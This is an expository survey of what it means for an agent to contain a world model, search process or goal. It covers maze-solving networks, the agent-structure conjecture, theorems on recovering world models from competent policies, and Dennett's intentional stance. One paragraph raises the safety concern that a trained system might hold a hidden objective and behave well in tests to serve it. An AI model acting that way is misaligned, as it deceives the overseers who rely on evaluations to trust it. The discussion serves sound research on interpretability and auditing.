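# What It Means for a System to Contain a World Model, a Search Process or a Goal

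## What is being asked

Researchers in artificial intelligence, neuroscience and philosophy often explain what a system does by saying that it contains a world model, a search process or a goal. A world model represents the system's surroundings, a search process works out plans, and a goal is what the plans are meant to achieve. People attribute all three to animals, ordinary computer programs and neural networks, whose behaviour depends on large sets of numbers learned in training rather than on rules that a person wrote. There is no generally accepted account of what it takes for a system to contain any of the three.

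A program moves through grid mazes one square at a time and nearly always reaches the exit, even in mazes that are new to it. Someone who watches it for a while is likely to claim that it has a map, that it searches for a route, and that it wants to reach the exit.

Each claim can be about the program's behaviour or about what is inside it. "It has a map" may mean that the program moves as if it had a map, never entering the same dead end twice and taking a short cut when one opens. Or it may mean that some part of the program's memory corresponds to the walls and corridors. "It searches" may mean that the program produces a good route for each new maze, or that some process inside it works the route out. "It wants the exit" may mean that the program reaches the exit from any starting square and takes another route when someone blocks a corridor, or that something inside it specifies the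 exit and a different specification would send it elsewhere.

Research on mazes contains both kinds of claim, those inferred from behaviour and those based on a network's internal states. *Continuous Thought Machines* (2025) describes a maze task intended to require a good internal world model. The network has to output a whole route at once and gets no positional information about the image. The paper concludes from the network's behaviour that it is better at building and using such a model. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) summarises work that examines networks' internal states. For example, Nolte and colleagues found that the internal states of networks trained on mazes represent which squares connect to which.

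A high score can mislead people about how a model achieved it. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) examined models that solve pictures of mazes with high accuracy, and found that they turn the picture into a grid of text and then go through paths step by step in words, stopping when the path is too long for the space they have. This is evidence against the claim that the models plan by eye, but it supports the claim that they use a map and a search, since a written grid is a kind of map and going through paths is a kind of search. Such claims also depend on what counts as part of the system. Language models that explore mazes often keep their map in a text note outside the network, and *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets* (2026) observes that such a note does not guarantee that the network has a corresponding internal state.

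### One policy, many implementations

Two words keep these readings apart. A *policy* is the mapping from what a system has observed, and any goal it is given, to what it does. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t, g),$$

where $h_t$ is the history of observations and actions up to time $t$, $g$ is the task, and the action $a_t$ comes from a probability distribution that depends on those two things. The notation leaves open how the system arrives at the action. An *implementation* is the program, network or physical mechanism that does the computing.

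Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make the same distinction in their textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, where they call the policy the "agent function" and the implementation the "agent program". Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. Its program can be a single rule: suck if the square is dirty, otherwise move to the other square. An experimenter could also describe the machine from outside by recording its response to every sequence of observations, but the table would never stop growing. *Behavior versus structure*, a page by the research group Dovetail, gives even simpler examples. The expressions $x + x$ and $2x$ are two procedures for one function, and quicksort and bubblesort return the same sorted list by different steps. Running time and length are properties of a procedure, and a function has them only in the sense that some procedure for it is the fastest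 or the shortest.

Now suppose that the maze program receives one binary observation per step (wall ahead, or no wall ahead) and runs for 20 steps. There are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ complete histories of observations. The program has to act at every step and not only at the last, so a full table of its behaviour needs a row for each partial history as well:

$$2 + 2^2 + \dots + 2^{20} = 2^{21} - 2 = 2{,}097{,}150 \text{ rows}.$$

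Past actions add no rows to the table if the policy is deterministic, because the observations then determine the actions. Goals add rows, so if the exit can be in any of 100 squares and the program is told which one, the table grows to about 210 million rows. Each further step roughly doubles that number. For chess, lecture slides from Drake University put the full table at $10^{150}$ entries or more.

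A table of 210 million rows fits on an ordinary computer, so two implementations of the maze policy are practical. The *mapping program* draws a grid from its observations, marks its own position, and at every step searches for the shortest route to the exit by checking all squares one move away, then all squares two moves away, and so on. The *lookup table* lists an action for every possible history and computes nothing else. Its maker filled it in beforehand by running the mapping program on every history, so the two behave identically for 20 steps. But erasing a wall from the mapping program's grid can change its choices after many histories, whereas editing one row of the table changes the action after only one.

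So if "it has a map" is a claim about behaviour, it is true of both programs or of neither. If it is a claim about internals, it is true of the mapping program but apparently not of the table. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) points out that no finite set of tests can show which of the two programs is inside a closed box, though knowing the program's length sometimes can.

A reader of that post questioned whether the difference matters, arguing that for most practical purposes, calculating a function is just a very good way of compressing its table, and that the particular algorithm nearly always matters more than whether it is a table. The post's author agreed that two programs with the same output on every conceivable input don't differ in any interesting way, but replied that a finite table eventually runs out. The mapping program keeps running at step 21, but the table has no row for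 that step. *robust finite policies are nontrivially structured*, a post on the same problem, completes such tables with one default action for all unlisted inputs, but at step 21 that action would be right only by luck. On this view, structure matters because it affects behaviour that nobody has yet observed.

Something similar happens in networks that are not lookup tables. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used only a network's output to test for a world model, in navigation among other cases. Quanta Magazine reported that their language model gave nearly perfect directions between points in Manhattan, but that its performance collapsed when they blocked 1% of the streets at random.

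### World models, search processes and goals

"World model" has two common senses. A model of the *state* represents how things are now, such as where the walls and the program are in the maze. A model of the *dynamics* represents what happens next, and in particular what each action does. It approximates $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, e)$, the probability of the next state given the present state, the action and the environment. Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), which popularized the phrase in machine learning, says that an agent should have both a good representation of the present and past and the ability to predict what comes next.

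A system can represent the current state of its world without representing how actions change it, and vice versa. A maze with an icy floor, where each move sends the program sliding until it hits a wall, has the same drawing as an ordinary maze, so an accurate drawing doesn't determine what a move does. Conversely, a program might correctly represent what "left" does but have lost track of its own position. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, set out criteria for state only and leave the simulation of actions to later work. They also exclude lookup tables. A program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, but they think it unhelpful to call that a model of the game.

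Others prefer a scale, such as the one by Jacob Andreas of MIT that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. It orders models by the questions they can be used to answer. The lowest level is a table of memorised answers, though Mitchell doubts that this should be called a model. The higher levels are a map of the solar system, which can show which planet is nearest the Sun; an orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, which can also show where they will be tomorrow; and a gravitational simulator, which can show what would happen if the Sun were heavier. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) says that "world model" lacks a precise definition, and in 2026 Zhu still finds its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous", noting that people can view even a bare policy as implicitly containing a model of the world.

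In the narrow sense, search is brute-force enumeration, which means listing the possible action sequences, working out where each leads, and picking the best. This is impractical for large mazes, because with four moves per step there are $4^{20}$ sequences of 20 moves, about 1.1 trillion. John Wentworth, who researches the theory of agents, calls it a misconception that search means brute-force enumeration. His *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) uses a wider sense, in which a search process is anything that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it or scores well on it.

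Wentworth's definition allows different methods, so a process can work backwards from the exit or forwards towards it, but it must handle a wide range of problems. A program that always follows the left-hand wall has no search process in this sense, because nobody can give it a destination and it never produces a plan. It still reaches the exit of every maze without loops, so an observer might well say that it was searching.

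A goal can likewise be a target of behaviour, meaning the state of affairs that a system tends to bring about, or an internal specification that determines which state of affairs that is. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a neural network for which this difference matters in practice. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right region of the maze, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the top right" described nearly the same behaviour. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Across about 5,000 mazes in which it had to choose, three simple distances predicted the choice with 82.4% accuracy, against 71.4% for always guessing cheese. The network therefore seems to have two targets of behaviour, and the layout of the maze influences which one it heads for.

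Mini and colleagues found that eleven of the network's channels (grids of internal values laid out like the maze) track where the cheese is. Setting just one of 32,768 values by hand often sent the network towards the corresponding place in the maze. This is good evidence for something like an internal specification, but not for a single or complete one, because moving the real cheese redirected the network more effectively than any of their edits did.

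A system can also have a goal when its behaviour suggests that it doesn't. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model move through text mazes. They then used a *probe*, a simple function trained to read a property of the world from a network's internal activations, to recover the maze as the model represented it. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the recovered one. A system pursuing a goal with an inaccurate map would produce that pattern, but chance would also produce it to some extent, since there are only four moves to choose from. Simple edits to the activations did not reliably change what the model did, so it is still unclear whether the model acts on the recovered map.

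### The agent-structure conjecture

The *agent-structure conjecture* is the informal claim that systems which robustly steer the world probably contain a world model and a search process. According to Dovetail's *Agent structure problem*, Scott Garrabrant raised the idea in a short post in 2019, and it became better known through Wentworth's 2022 version. Wentworth adopted a formulation by Thomas Kwa, who had offered 5,000 dollars for a precise statement with a proof or disproof. The premise is that a system steers far-away parts of the world into a relatively small set of states, and Wentworth added that it must do so robustly. The conclusion is that the system very likely has an internal world model and search process. Wentworth requires these to be parts with an interface to the rest of the system, and he does not count results showing only that a system behaves as if it had them.

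Dovetail calls this a "pre-formal" conjecture, and Alex Altair's sketch of a possible theorem leaves most of its terms undefined, so it can't yet be proved or refuted. If containing a world model only means behaving like something that has one, the conjecture is close to trivial. If it means having a grid in memory, and any implementation is admissible, the lookup table is a counterexample. Some versions allow the structure to lie in whatever process filled in the table, on the grounds that a table so large must have come from somewhere. An interesting version needs a definition that excludes the table but could still include a messy, capable network. It also needs to specify which implementations are likely, because "probably" has no meaning without that.

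The answer matters beyond the conjecture. Several research groups report that language models plan ahead, choosing a later word before they produce the words that lead up to it. Whether that is planning depends on what counts as a search process. Safety researchers worry that a trained system might have a hidden objective and behave well in tests because doing so serves that objective. This worry is about what is inside the system now if goals are internal specifications, but if goals are targets of behaviour, it can only be about what the policy does after histories that nobody has tried. Dovetail argues that if the conjecture is true, an observer could infer from performance alone at least how agent-like a system is inside, and that if it is false, there could be reliable systems without agent structure, which Dovetail considers less dangerous.

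The proposals for what "contains" should mean run roughly from the most permissive to the strictest. Under the weakest, a system contains a world model if an outside procedure that sees only its policy can compute one. Under another, a system has a model or a goal when attributing one to it gives an observer the best description of its behaviour. Researchers who examine the inside of networks require internal states from which one can read the state of the world, and which change the output when someone changes them. In an approach from information theory, the question is what a memory of limited capacity must hold if past observations can affect later actions only through it. On Wentworth's account, the system must have a separate part that interacts with the rest only through a defined interface. One test specifically for search and goals is whether someone can change the goal specification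 and get a system that competently pursues something else.

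## Contained as recoverable from behaviour

The weakest proposal is that a system contains a world model if an outsider can compute the model from the system's policy. The model in question is of the environment's dynamics, meaning what each action does in each state. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives the best argument for this proposal. It proves that if an agent is competent at a wide enough range of goals, its policy determines the transition probabilities of its environment to within a known error.

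Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a model. Richens and colleagues address a newer problem, which is to recover the model from a policy and a set of known goals. They argue against the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit representation of it. Many later systems are "model-free" in this spirit, meaning that their designers train them to act well without building in anything that predicts consequences. If the theorem applies to these systems, they have still acquired the information that a predictive model would contain.

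### Environments, goals and competence

The environment is a *controlled Markov process*. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of at least two actions, and a table of transition probabilities, where $P_{ss'}(a)$ is the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. There is no reward. The probabilities stay the same over time, the agent can reach every state from every other, and it always sees which state it is in. One example is a maze with a slippery floor, where the move "left" might work 70% of the time in a certain square and otherwise leave the agent where it was.

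A simple goal specifies a set of states, or of state-action pairs, and whether the agent should reach one of them now, at the next step or eventually. The agent achieves a *composite goal* by completing any one of several sequences of simple goals. The goal's *depth* $n$ is the number of simple goals in the longest sequence. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The repair is a fixed series of actions, each of which must have the right result. A good robot will find an engineer if the repair is likely to fail.

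Richens and colleagues measure competence against the best possible policy. An agent has a *failure rate* of at most $\delta$ if, for every composite goal $g$ of depth $n$ or less,

$$P(g \text{ achieved} \mid \pi, s_0) \ge (1-\delta)\, \max_{\pi'} P(g \text{ achieved} \mid \pi', s_0).$$

So if the best policy would succeed half the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.2$ must succeed at least 40% of the time. This definition doesn't depend on how the agent works or how it was trained.

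A *world model* is then any set of estimates $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ whose errors stay within a known bound. Theorem 1 covers deterministic agents that meet the condition for some $n > 1$. It states that the policy alone determines estimates with

$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The bound is widest at $P = 0.5$. If an agent is optimal up to depth 51, the estimate is off by at most $\sqrt{0.5/50} = 0.1$. If an agent achieves only half the best success rate, but does so up to depth 201, the estimate is off by at most $\sqrt{0.5/100} \approx 0.07$. An estimate from a mediocre agent with a long horizon can therefore be more accurate than one from an optimal agent with a short horizon.

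### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose the outsider wants to know how often "left" works in the slippery square. He gives the program a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- Open with the move "left", then go to the square and try "left" there ten times in all, with at most $k$ successes.
- Open with the move "up", then make the same ten attempts, with more than $k$ successes.

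The opening move is only a signal, but a program that opens with "left" can no longer succeed in the other way. The outsider notes the opening move, ignores the rest, and then repeats the question with a larger $k$.

If "left" works 70% of the time, the chance of at most six successes in ten attempts is 35%, and the chance of more than six is 65%. An optimal program therefore opens with "up" when $k = 6$. At $k = 7$ the chances are 62% and 38%, so it opens with "left". The algorithm takes the smallest $k$ at which the program opens with "left", subtracts a half and divides by the number of attempts, which gives $6.5/10 = 0.65$.

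A program with $\delta = 0.5$ may choose the worse option as long as it is at least half as likely as the better one. In this example it could switch at six, seven or eight, so the estimate could be 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75. More attempts narrow the range. In general, with $m$ attempts and $X$ successes, the switching point $k^*$ must satisfy

$$P(X \le k^*) \ge \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta} \quad\text{and}\quad P(X \ge k^*) \ge \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}.$$

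When $\delta = 0$, both right-hand sides are one half, and $k^*$ is the median number of successes. When $\delta$ is larger, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality shows that $k^*$ is within $\sqrt{mp(1-p)/(1-\delta)}$ of the average $mp$, where $p$ is the true probability. Dividing by $m$ gives the theorem, since a goal with $m$ attempts has depth $2m+1$.

A wrong estimate would make the agent fail more often. Suppose a move works half the time, but the agent acts as if it worked 60% of the time. If the outsider sets $m = 100$ and $k = 59$, the agent chooses "more than 59", which by its own estimate has a 54% chance of success. The true chance is 2.8%, so its failure rate on that goal is about 97%. The other option would have succeeded 97.2% of the time.

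To get the full model, the outsider repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 combinations. With 100 attempts per goal, trying every $k$ takes up to 200,000 questions. Richens and colleagues point out that a binary search is much quicker. It would take about 14,000 questions.

Rare transitions remain hard to recover. At depth 51 and $\delta = 0$, the permitted error for an event of probability 0.01 is about 0.02, twice the probability, so an agent can be competent by this standard and know almost nothing about rare events. The permitted error is zero for events that are certain or impossible.

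### Why call this containment?

The strongest point in favour of the proposal is that the extraction algorithm is given so little information about the environment. A probe fitted to a network's activations may have learned part of the answer itself, since fitting it requires examples of the right answer. The algorithm of Richens and colleagues needs no examples. It is the same for every agent and every environment of this kind, and its only inputs are the policy and the names of the states and actions. If it returns accurate figures about a slippery floor, the information can only have come from the policy. The algorithm also needs no access to the network's weights, which companies often keep secret.

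The proposal makes no distinction between the mapping program and the lookup table, because they have the same policy. The table does hold the transition probability, though in an awkward notation. For one transition and 100 attempts, it needs a row for the opening move at each value of $k$. If the table is optimal, the entry is "up" in every row until $k$ reaches the median and "left" from there on, so the row where the entry changes gives the probability to about the nearest hundredth. But nothing in the table uses the probability to work out an answer.

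Richens and colleagues say that the theorem proves that a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan. They make no deeper claims about what the agent knows, but they do infer that a competent agent's activations must encode a model, since the policy is a function of the activations. The encoding could still be as awkward as the table's.

The algorithm can also miss knowledge. An agent with an excellent model but a poor planner may fail at so many goals that little can be recovered from its choices, though a probe might still find the model. The theorem also concerns the environment's true dynamics, not the agent's own view of them. To recover that view, Richens and colleagues instead require the agent to be nearly optimal according to its own model. The algorithm then returns that model, whether or not it is accurate, but this version assumes from the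 start that the agent has one.

### Agents with only immediate goals

The theorem guarantees nothing at depth 1, and Theorem 2 shows that a different proof would not remove this limit. Theorem 2 concerns agents that are optimal for every goal of the form "be in one of these states at the next step". Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to reach one of those states. If it moves left to reach the next square, an observer learns that "left" is at least as likely to work as any other move. The probabilities could still be 0.9 for "left" and 0.1 for "right", or 0.2 for both.

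The proof relies on ties of this kind. If every action has the same effect, every choice is optimal for every immediate goal, whatever the transition probabilities are. Any optimal policy for immediate goals is then compatible with any value of any single probability, so no procedure can narrow that value down from the policy.

A short-sighted agent's policy still contains some information about the environment's dynamics, because it ranks the actions for every immediate goal. This isn't a world model as Richens and colleagues define it, because it doesn't give numerical estimates of the transition probabilities. Those estimates can be recovered from an agent's behaviour on longer goals, which make it compare, for example, ten attempts at one thing with ten attempts at another.

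### The experiment

Richens and colleagues also tried the extraction on agents that break the theorem's main assumption. The environment had 20 states and 5 actions, with random transition probabilities and at most five possible outcomes for each action in each state. The agents learned from random walks through it of between 500 and 10,000 steps. For each length the researchers trained ten agents, each on a different walk, and then questioned their policies with a simpler version of the algorithm. These were the average errors in the recovered probabilities for three of the eleven lengths:

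| Maximum depth of the goals | 500 steps of training | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the worst-case failure rate was 1, and the theorem gives no guarantee at that rate. The recovered models were still good whenever the agents did well on average. Richens and colleagues compared agents by the greatest depth $n$ at which each agent kept its average failure rate to 4%. The error in the recovered models fell roughly as $n^{-1/2}$, as in the theorem's bound.

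That rate applies as agents get better, not as the same agent is questioned for longer. For a fixed amount of training, the error hardly changes once the goals are deeper than about 50. This is probably because the agents' own estimates were imperfect, and more detailed questions can't correct them.

A more serious limitation is that all the agents were model-based. They estimated the transition probabilities from their random walks and used those estimates to calculate their answer to each either-or question. So the experiment shows that the algorithm can recover a model that is known to be there, from behaviour alone and under loose conditions. It doesn't test the more surprising claim that an agent trained without a model will have one.

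### How much the premise assumes

A sceptic may object that the goals test almost directly for knowledge of the success rate. An agent needs a good estimate of that rate to choose well between "at most 59 successes in 100" and "more than 59". If competence includes making such choices well, it is not surprising that competent agents have that estimate.

The objection has some force. The theorem's premise covers all composite goals up to depth $n$, but the proof uses only the either-or bets, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. They welcome this because it means that a small set of simple tasks is enough to teach an agent what it would need for any other task. But it also means that competence at ordinary tasks, such as reaching the exit of a maze, doesn't establish the conclusion. Nayebi (2026) makes the general point in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that no theorem of this sort can show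 that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

The bets are also unwieldy. A goal with 100 attempts, written out as a choice between sequences, has $2^{100}$ of them, or about $10^{30}$. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) uses goals that offer only two sequences. The outsider asks whether the agent would rather aim for $r$ successes in a row or $s$ failures in a row, which have probabilities $p^r$ and $(1-p)^s$. Suppose an optimal agent prefers one success to four failures in a row, but three failures in a row to one success. Those two answers place $p$ between about 0.28 and 0.32. The error shrinks at a rate of $\log n / n$, and the number of goals in the proof grows only in proportion to $n$. The agent needs much less competence for these goals, but they don't answer the sceptic, because they are still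 bets on a single probability.

The procedure also requires the outsider to vary the agent's task, not just watch its behaviour. As *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) observes, the agent in all these theorems is a mapping from a known task to a policy, and the outsider recovers the model by changing the task. Someone who follows an animal around, or who has a program with one fixed goal, sees the policy for a single goal and has no way to see the policies for others.

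### Random choices and hidden states

Theorem 1 requires a deterministic agent that always sees the state of its environment. Cifuentes, who works at Dovetail, removes both conditions.

An agent that chooses at random reveals less. If it tosses a coin to decide its opening move and then plays perfectly, it achieves every either-or goal half the time. Even the best policy can't succeed more than 100% of the time, so the agent's failure rate relative to the best policy is at most 0.5, yet it shows no sign of knowing any probability. Cifuentes therefore requires $\delta < 0.5$. With 100 attempts, $p = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.4$, his bound allows an error of 0.117, compared with 0.065 for a deterministic agent. Both bounds go to zero as the number of attempts grows, so randomising doesn't remove the need for a model in the long run.

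Cifuentes proves that the same bound holds when states are hidden and the agent sees only an observation that depends on the state, even if every state looks the same. If an agent that can never tell which state it is in were competent in this sense, its policy would still determine the whole transition function.

Cifuentes explains that this is possible because the goals have no deadline, so an agent that moves at random will eventually make all the required attempts. The agent needs knowledge only for its first move, when it has to judge which outcome is more likely. Because the goals refer to the true states, the agent can also achieve one without noticing. Cifuentes expects that the result might fail if delay were penalised. He adds that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent in a world where everything looks alike could be optimal without knowing any of the transition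 probabilities.

This extends the theorem, but it also supports the complaint about bets, because the recovered model may have nothing to do with how the agent navigates.

Nayebi treats hidden states in terms of observations, and his results are correspondingly more cautious. He considers bets on whether an event will follow a series of actions, such as "after two moves left, the sensor will report a wall". Even perfect choices on such bets don't reveal the probabilities, because an agent should bet on the wall whether its chance is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi constructs pairs of environments in which the best bet is always the same although the probabilities differ. An outsider can recover the probabilities by letting the agent choose between betting on the event and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. As the outsider raises that chance, the agent switches to the ticket when the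 two options are equally good, and the ticket's chance of winning at that point equals the probability of the event.

Low failure on these bets lets the outsider recover predictions about future observations, but not, in general, the hidden transition probabilities, because different hidden worlds can produce the same observations. This doesn't contradict Cifuentes, whose agent has to succeed at goals about states it can't see.

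### Uneven competence

Real agents are better at some goals than others. Nayebi proves a version of the theorem that requires only the average failure rate over the diagnostic goals to be low. This helps explain why the experiment succeeded with agents that failed some goals completely, although the guarantee is loose. With 100 attempts and an average failure rate of 4%, it allows an average error of about 0.22, plus a further small term.

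In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to the idea of uniform competence. They prove that a suboptimal deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and the goal will exceed any given failure rate below 1 on some deep enough goal. The agent that mistakes 0.5 for 0.6 is an example, since enough attempts will expose any fixed error. They also claim that universal agents are impossible, which is stronger than what they prove. The proof doesn't cover agents with memory, and it leaves open that an agent might keep a uniform failure rate up to some fixed depth, which is all that Theorem 1 assumes. But it does undermine the reading of that theorem on which a mediocre agent yields a model of any desired accuracy if the goals are long enough, because the agent's failure rate won't stay fixed as the goals get longer.

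Their alternative is to certify one transition at a time. They ask the agent to choose between exactly $r$ successes and exactly $r+1$, which gives an error of at most

$$\frac{1}{2(m+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,p(1-p)$$

for $m$ attempts and $\delta < 0.5$. For $p = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and 100 attempts this is 0.037, while the bound of Richens and colleagues is 0.053. With 1,000 attempts the order is reversed, at 0.032 and 0.017, because the second term of the new bound doesn't shrink as the attempts increase.

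The procedure certifies a transition only if its true probability lies in the range that the agent's choices imply, so whoever runs it must already know that probability or have a good estimate of it. The certified estimates are therefore accurate partly because of this selection. In a maze with 625 states, Lu and colleagues put a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent reached the key and the door by nearly optimal routes, but it often got stuck in loops on the pen-and-paper task. Certification is useful for auditing an agent in a simulator, but less useful for what Richens and colleagues have in mind, which is extracting models of domains that the agent understands better than its overseers do.

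The same paper warns against inferring a model from behaviour without checking whether the agent succeeds. If an agent falls short on a set of goals in the real environment, there is always a false model of that environment in which the same behaviour counts as competent. Behaviour alone therefore can't distinguish an agent that is competent in one environment from an agent that is incompetent in another. The theorem recovers a model of the real environment only because it assumes the agent succeeds there.

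### Changes in the environment

Theorem 1 is about agents that can handle new goals in a fixed environment. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt had proved a related result in 2024 about agents that can handle changes in the environment. They showed that an agent that does nearly as well as possible across a large enough family of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data.

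This requires more knowledge, as Richens and colleagues show by comparing the two results. Suppose the state consists of a room's temperature and a thermometer's reading, and the temperature determines the reading at each moment. The transition function describes how turning on the heater affects both, which is enough to plan for any goal. But almost any such function is equally compatible with the reading determining the temperature. An agent must know which one determines the other to cope with someone installing a faulty thermometer, but not to cope with new goals.

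Nayebi points out another limit, which is that the recovered probabilities are enough to answer questions about interventions but not counterfactual questions. They give how likely the program is to slip if it goes left, but not whether a program that has just slipped while going left would also have slipped if it had gone right. That depends on how chance affects the two moves together, which even a perfect transition function doesn't specify.

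### Good predictions without a coherent world

The theorems show that competence implies a model. Vafa and colleagues instead tested whether systems that predict well behave as if they had a coherent model. Their tests compare pairs of histories, such as two routes. A model that keeps track of the streets should allow the same continuations after two routes that end at the same junction. If the routes end at different junctions, it should allow some continuation after one but not the other.

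A system can break them and still score very highly at predicting the next turn, because the same turn is legal at many junctions. The language model in the Manhattan test could therefore do well on the usual map, where giving directions seldom requires knowing exactly which streets meet where. It did worse when the researchers closed some of the streets, because finding a detour does require that knowledge.

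The Manhattan result is consistent with Theorem 1, since nobody showed that the language model was competent at goals that test each transition separately. But it does show that narrower competence implies little about whether a system contains a world model. On the recoverability view, that depends on how the system would act under a large range of goals, and strong performance on one type of task may cover only a small part of that range.

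## Contained as the best description an observer can give

You can predict the maze program's next move by working through its code line by line. It is usually quicker to assume that the program wants to reach the exit and believes there are walls where it has met them, and then work out what it would sensibly do. In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett treats the success of this second method as the test of whether a system has beliefs and goals. The test covers goals as well as world models and, unlike the theorems on recovering the true dynamics from a policy, allows a system's beliefs to be false.

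### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. In the *physical stance*, the observer uses the laws of physics and the thing's make-up. In the *design stance*, the observer assumes that the thing works as its maker intended, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. In the *intentional stance*, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

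An observer can describe almost anything as having a goal, but the description doesn't always help. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing computer. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo plays well even without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it is mostly a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. So a description in terms of goals can be the best one even for a system that only reacts.

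Dennett contrasts two views of belief. For a realist, having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact that an observer can only guess at. For an interpretationist, it is more like having style or talent. Philosophers usually call Dennett an instrumentalist, as Protevi (2016) notes, because he treats talk of beliefs as a strategy for prediction. But he also holds that the strategy works because it picks up real patterns.

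Dennett imagines Martians who can predict people by calculating the motion of every particle. A Martian and a human listen to a woman's phone call with her husband. He is bringing his boss home to dinner, and she asks him to buy wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian needs an enormous calculation to predict the same thing, so the human's success looks like a miracle to him. Dennett says, in a passage quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, that such patterns absorb "physical perturbations and variations that might as well be considered random". For example, the prediction holds whichever road the husband takes home.

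In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a bit-by-bit list, whether or not anyone has found it. His example is a 900-dot picture of black and white stripes in which some dots are the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If nine are wrong, an observer can instead give a short rule for the stripes and the positions of the nine errors, at about ten bits each. If half the dots are wrong at random, the rule saves nothing and there is no pattern. Two observers may prefer different descriptions, one simpler and the other with fewer errors, and Dennett thought there might be no further fact about which of them is right.

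By this standard, the mapping program and the lookup table have the same beliefs and goals, since the same description predicts both. Dennett held that people first find that the intentional stance works for a system, and only then try to interpret some of its internal states as representations.

### Savage's theorem and the random program

Decision theory has an older result that also derives beliefs and goals from choices. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage considered a person who chooses between acts. An act is a function from states of the world to outcomes, so "take an umbrella" has one outcome if it rains and another if it doesn't. Savage assumed that the person can rank all possible acts consistently. For example, when two acts have the same outcome in some state, that state must not affect which of them she prefers. Given this and several other axioms, there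 is a utility function $u$ and a probability distribution $P$ such that

$$f \succeq g \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)] \ge \mathbb{E}_P[u(g)].$$

The distribution is unique, and so is the utility function apart from its zero point and unit.

Anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms therefore acts as if she had a definite belief and a definite goal. But the theorem doesn't imply that she learned the belief from evidence or that it is accurate.

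If a maze program picks every move uniformly at random, an observer can interpret this as indifference. A program that values all outcomes equally maximises its expected utility with any policy, whatever it believes. Savage's axioms exclude someone who is indifferent to everything, but the observer can instead say that the program badly wants to reach the exit and believes that its moves don't affect whether it gets there. This goal and belief make every move optimal, even though the program has learned nothing and the belief is false.

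The uniqueness of $P$ also depends on assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Suppose someone is indifferent between getting a pound if it rains and getting a pound if it stays dry. She may think the two equally likely, or she may think that rain has an 80% chance and value a pound four times as much on a dry day, since $0.8 \times 1 = 0.2 \times 4$. Someone observing a policy also has much less information than Savage's full ranking, because they see only which of the available actions the system takes.

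Dennett's test gives a better answer about the random program. Suppose we say that the program wants the exit but thinks its moves are useless. That description predicts each of the four moves with probability one quarter at best, which is no better than saying "it moves at random". Formal versions of the intentional stance make this comparison explicit.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues compare two kinds of explanation using Bayes' rule. They describe a *device* directly, by its mapping from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* by the function that it optimises. The observer starts with equal confidence in the two kinds, and after seeing some behaviour assigns the probability

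$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_d + M_g},$$

where $M_g$ is the weighted average of the probabilities that the agent hypotheses gave to the observed actions, and $M_d$ is the same for the device hypotheses.

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. In the agent hypotheses, the triangle heads for one of the balloons and makes a best move with some fixed but unknown probability. In the device hypotheses, it reacts only to its own last move and to what is in front of it. These inputs give 24 contexts and over $10^{14}$ deterministic rules.

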